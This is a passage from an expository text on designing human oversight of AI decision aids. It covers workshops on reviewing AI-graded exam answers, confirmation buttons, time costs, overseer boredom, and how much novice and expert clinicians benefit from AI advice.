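Most of these experiments ask people to decide one case at a time, but overseers often face a pile of finished decisions and have to choose which to look at. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops to find out how people approach such a task. The 12 participants, in four groups of three, were psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience.

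A language model had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. The participants had 20 minutes to check the grades on paper, about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had needed, and in a second session each group built a paper model of its ideal screen.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves, then comparing their grades with the AI's. They could not finish and found the work inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. One participant looked for answers that had received too many points, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have failed by mistake, and enjoyed the work more because it seemed worthwhile.

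That second strategy is humane, but it would leave every overgenerous grade uncorrected. If the model gave overgenerous grades mainly to students who write fluently, an overseer who reviewed only failing grades would never notice. Fairness therefore depends as much on how overseers choose cases as on how carefully they read each one.

The four groups tried to design interfaces that would have users oversee the grading instead of doing it themselves. All four sorted or grouped the answers so that users could concentrate on important ones, such as borderline fails or answers graded with low certainty. Some added reminders to take breaks or stop. Two left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, because such buttons encourage people to regrade every answer.

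Gitau recommends nearly the opposite. He wants doctors to explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record, using screens that make it easy to disagree. The two proposals suit different tasks. A pathologist is answerable for each patient's diagnosis, and without a confirmation, no person would have made that diagnosis. The graders had 82 finished results and time to read only a few properly, so confirming all 82 would have meant falsely stating that someone had checked each one. Removing the button is honest only if the university also stops claiming that a person approved every grade.

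The participants also wanted company. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with other tutors. This might help overseers notice patterns, though students might dislike having their answers shared. Another group gave the AI a human name and face. Several wanted to discuss grades with it as a colleague and share the responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias and overreliance. It could also make users feel less responsible for the grades, even though no one else had taken on that responsibility.

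From the workshops and a psychological theory of good work, Faas and colleagues derived 12 considerations for designers, such as variety, feedback, a clear role and contact with colleagues. They present these as points to think about because the considerations can conflict. For example, telling an overseer how many students her corrections helped may motivate her, but telling her how many answers she hasn't read may send her back to grading all of them. Nobody built the screens or tested whether they help people find errors. The workshops do add to the experiments the point that boredom and a vague role can defeat oversight, however the interface displays percentages.

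### Time, annoyance and unequal benefits

AI advice often saves time, but most ways of making people think use up some of that time. The knee clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan without the system and 9.4 seconds with it. If the triage screen that raised accuracy from 85.0 to 87.1 percent took the nurse 20 seconds longer per patient, 4,000 patients would require about 22 more hours of nursing time. The hospital would get 83 more correct triage levels, at 16 minutes of nursing time each. That is worthwhile if the corrected mistakes are dangerous, but patients in the queue would also wait longer.

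Users who dislike an interface will find ways around it. A nurse who has to enter her own urgency level before seeing the tool's can type 3 every time, and one who has to wait for the tool's rating can look at her phone. Designers can require the extra step only where an error would be serious and a check is feasible, for instance when the tool rates a patient with chest pain as low urgency. They can also make the step short enough that doing it properly takes little longer than evading it.

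More reliable AI may make it harder to keep users judging for themselves. In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI improves. A nurse who finds one mistake in every seven recommendations has a reason to keep looking. If she finds one in 500, she may reasonably feel that she is wasting her time, even though the patient affected by that mistake needs her just as much.

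The benefits also differ between users. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were less affected by them. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing also helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. So it may help least the users who need it most, and their patients would be harmed by the resulting mistakes.

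*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that less experienced users have the most to gain from good advice and often the most to lose from bad advice. Among the knee clinicians, accuracy rose by 16.5 percentage points for those without sports-medicine training and by 1.7 for the experts. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* compared medical students with doctors diagnosing ear infections. The students were the most likely to let a wrong suggestion mislead them and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the suggestion was right. Telling such users to trust the system less would fix the first mistake but worsen the second, because they lack a way to tell good advice from bad.

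Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced users too. In the mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But a hospital still has good reason to give new and experienced nurses different screens. New nurses could see the tool's reasons in a form they can check at the bedside, and get weekly feedback on their patients. Experienced nurses could decide before seeing the tool's advice, because they lose little when they reject correct advice. The hospital would have to measure *c*, *w* and the time taken separately for each group, because an overall average could hide that a screen helps experienced nurses but harms new nurses' patients.
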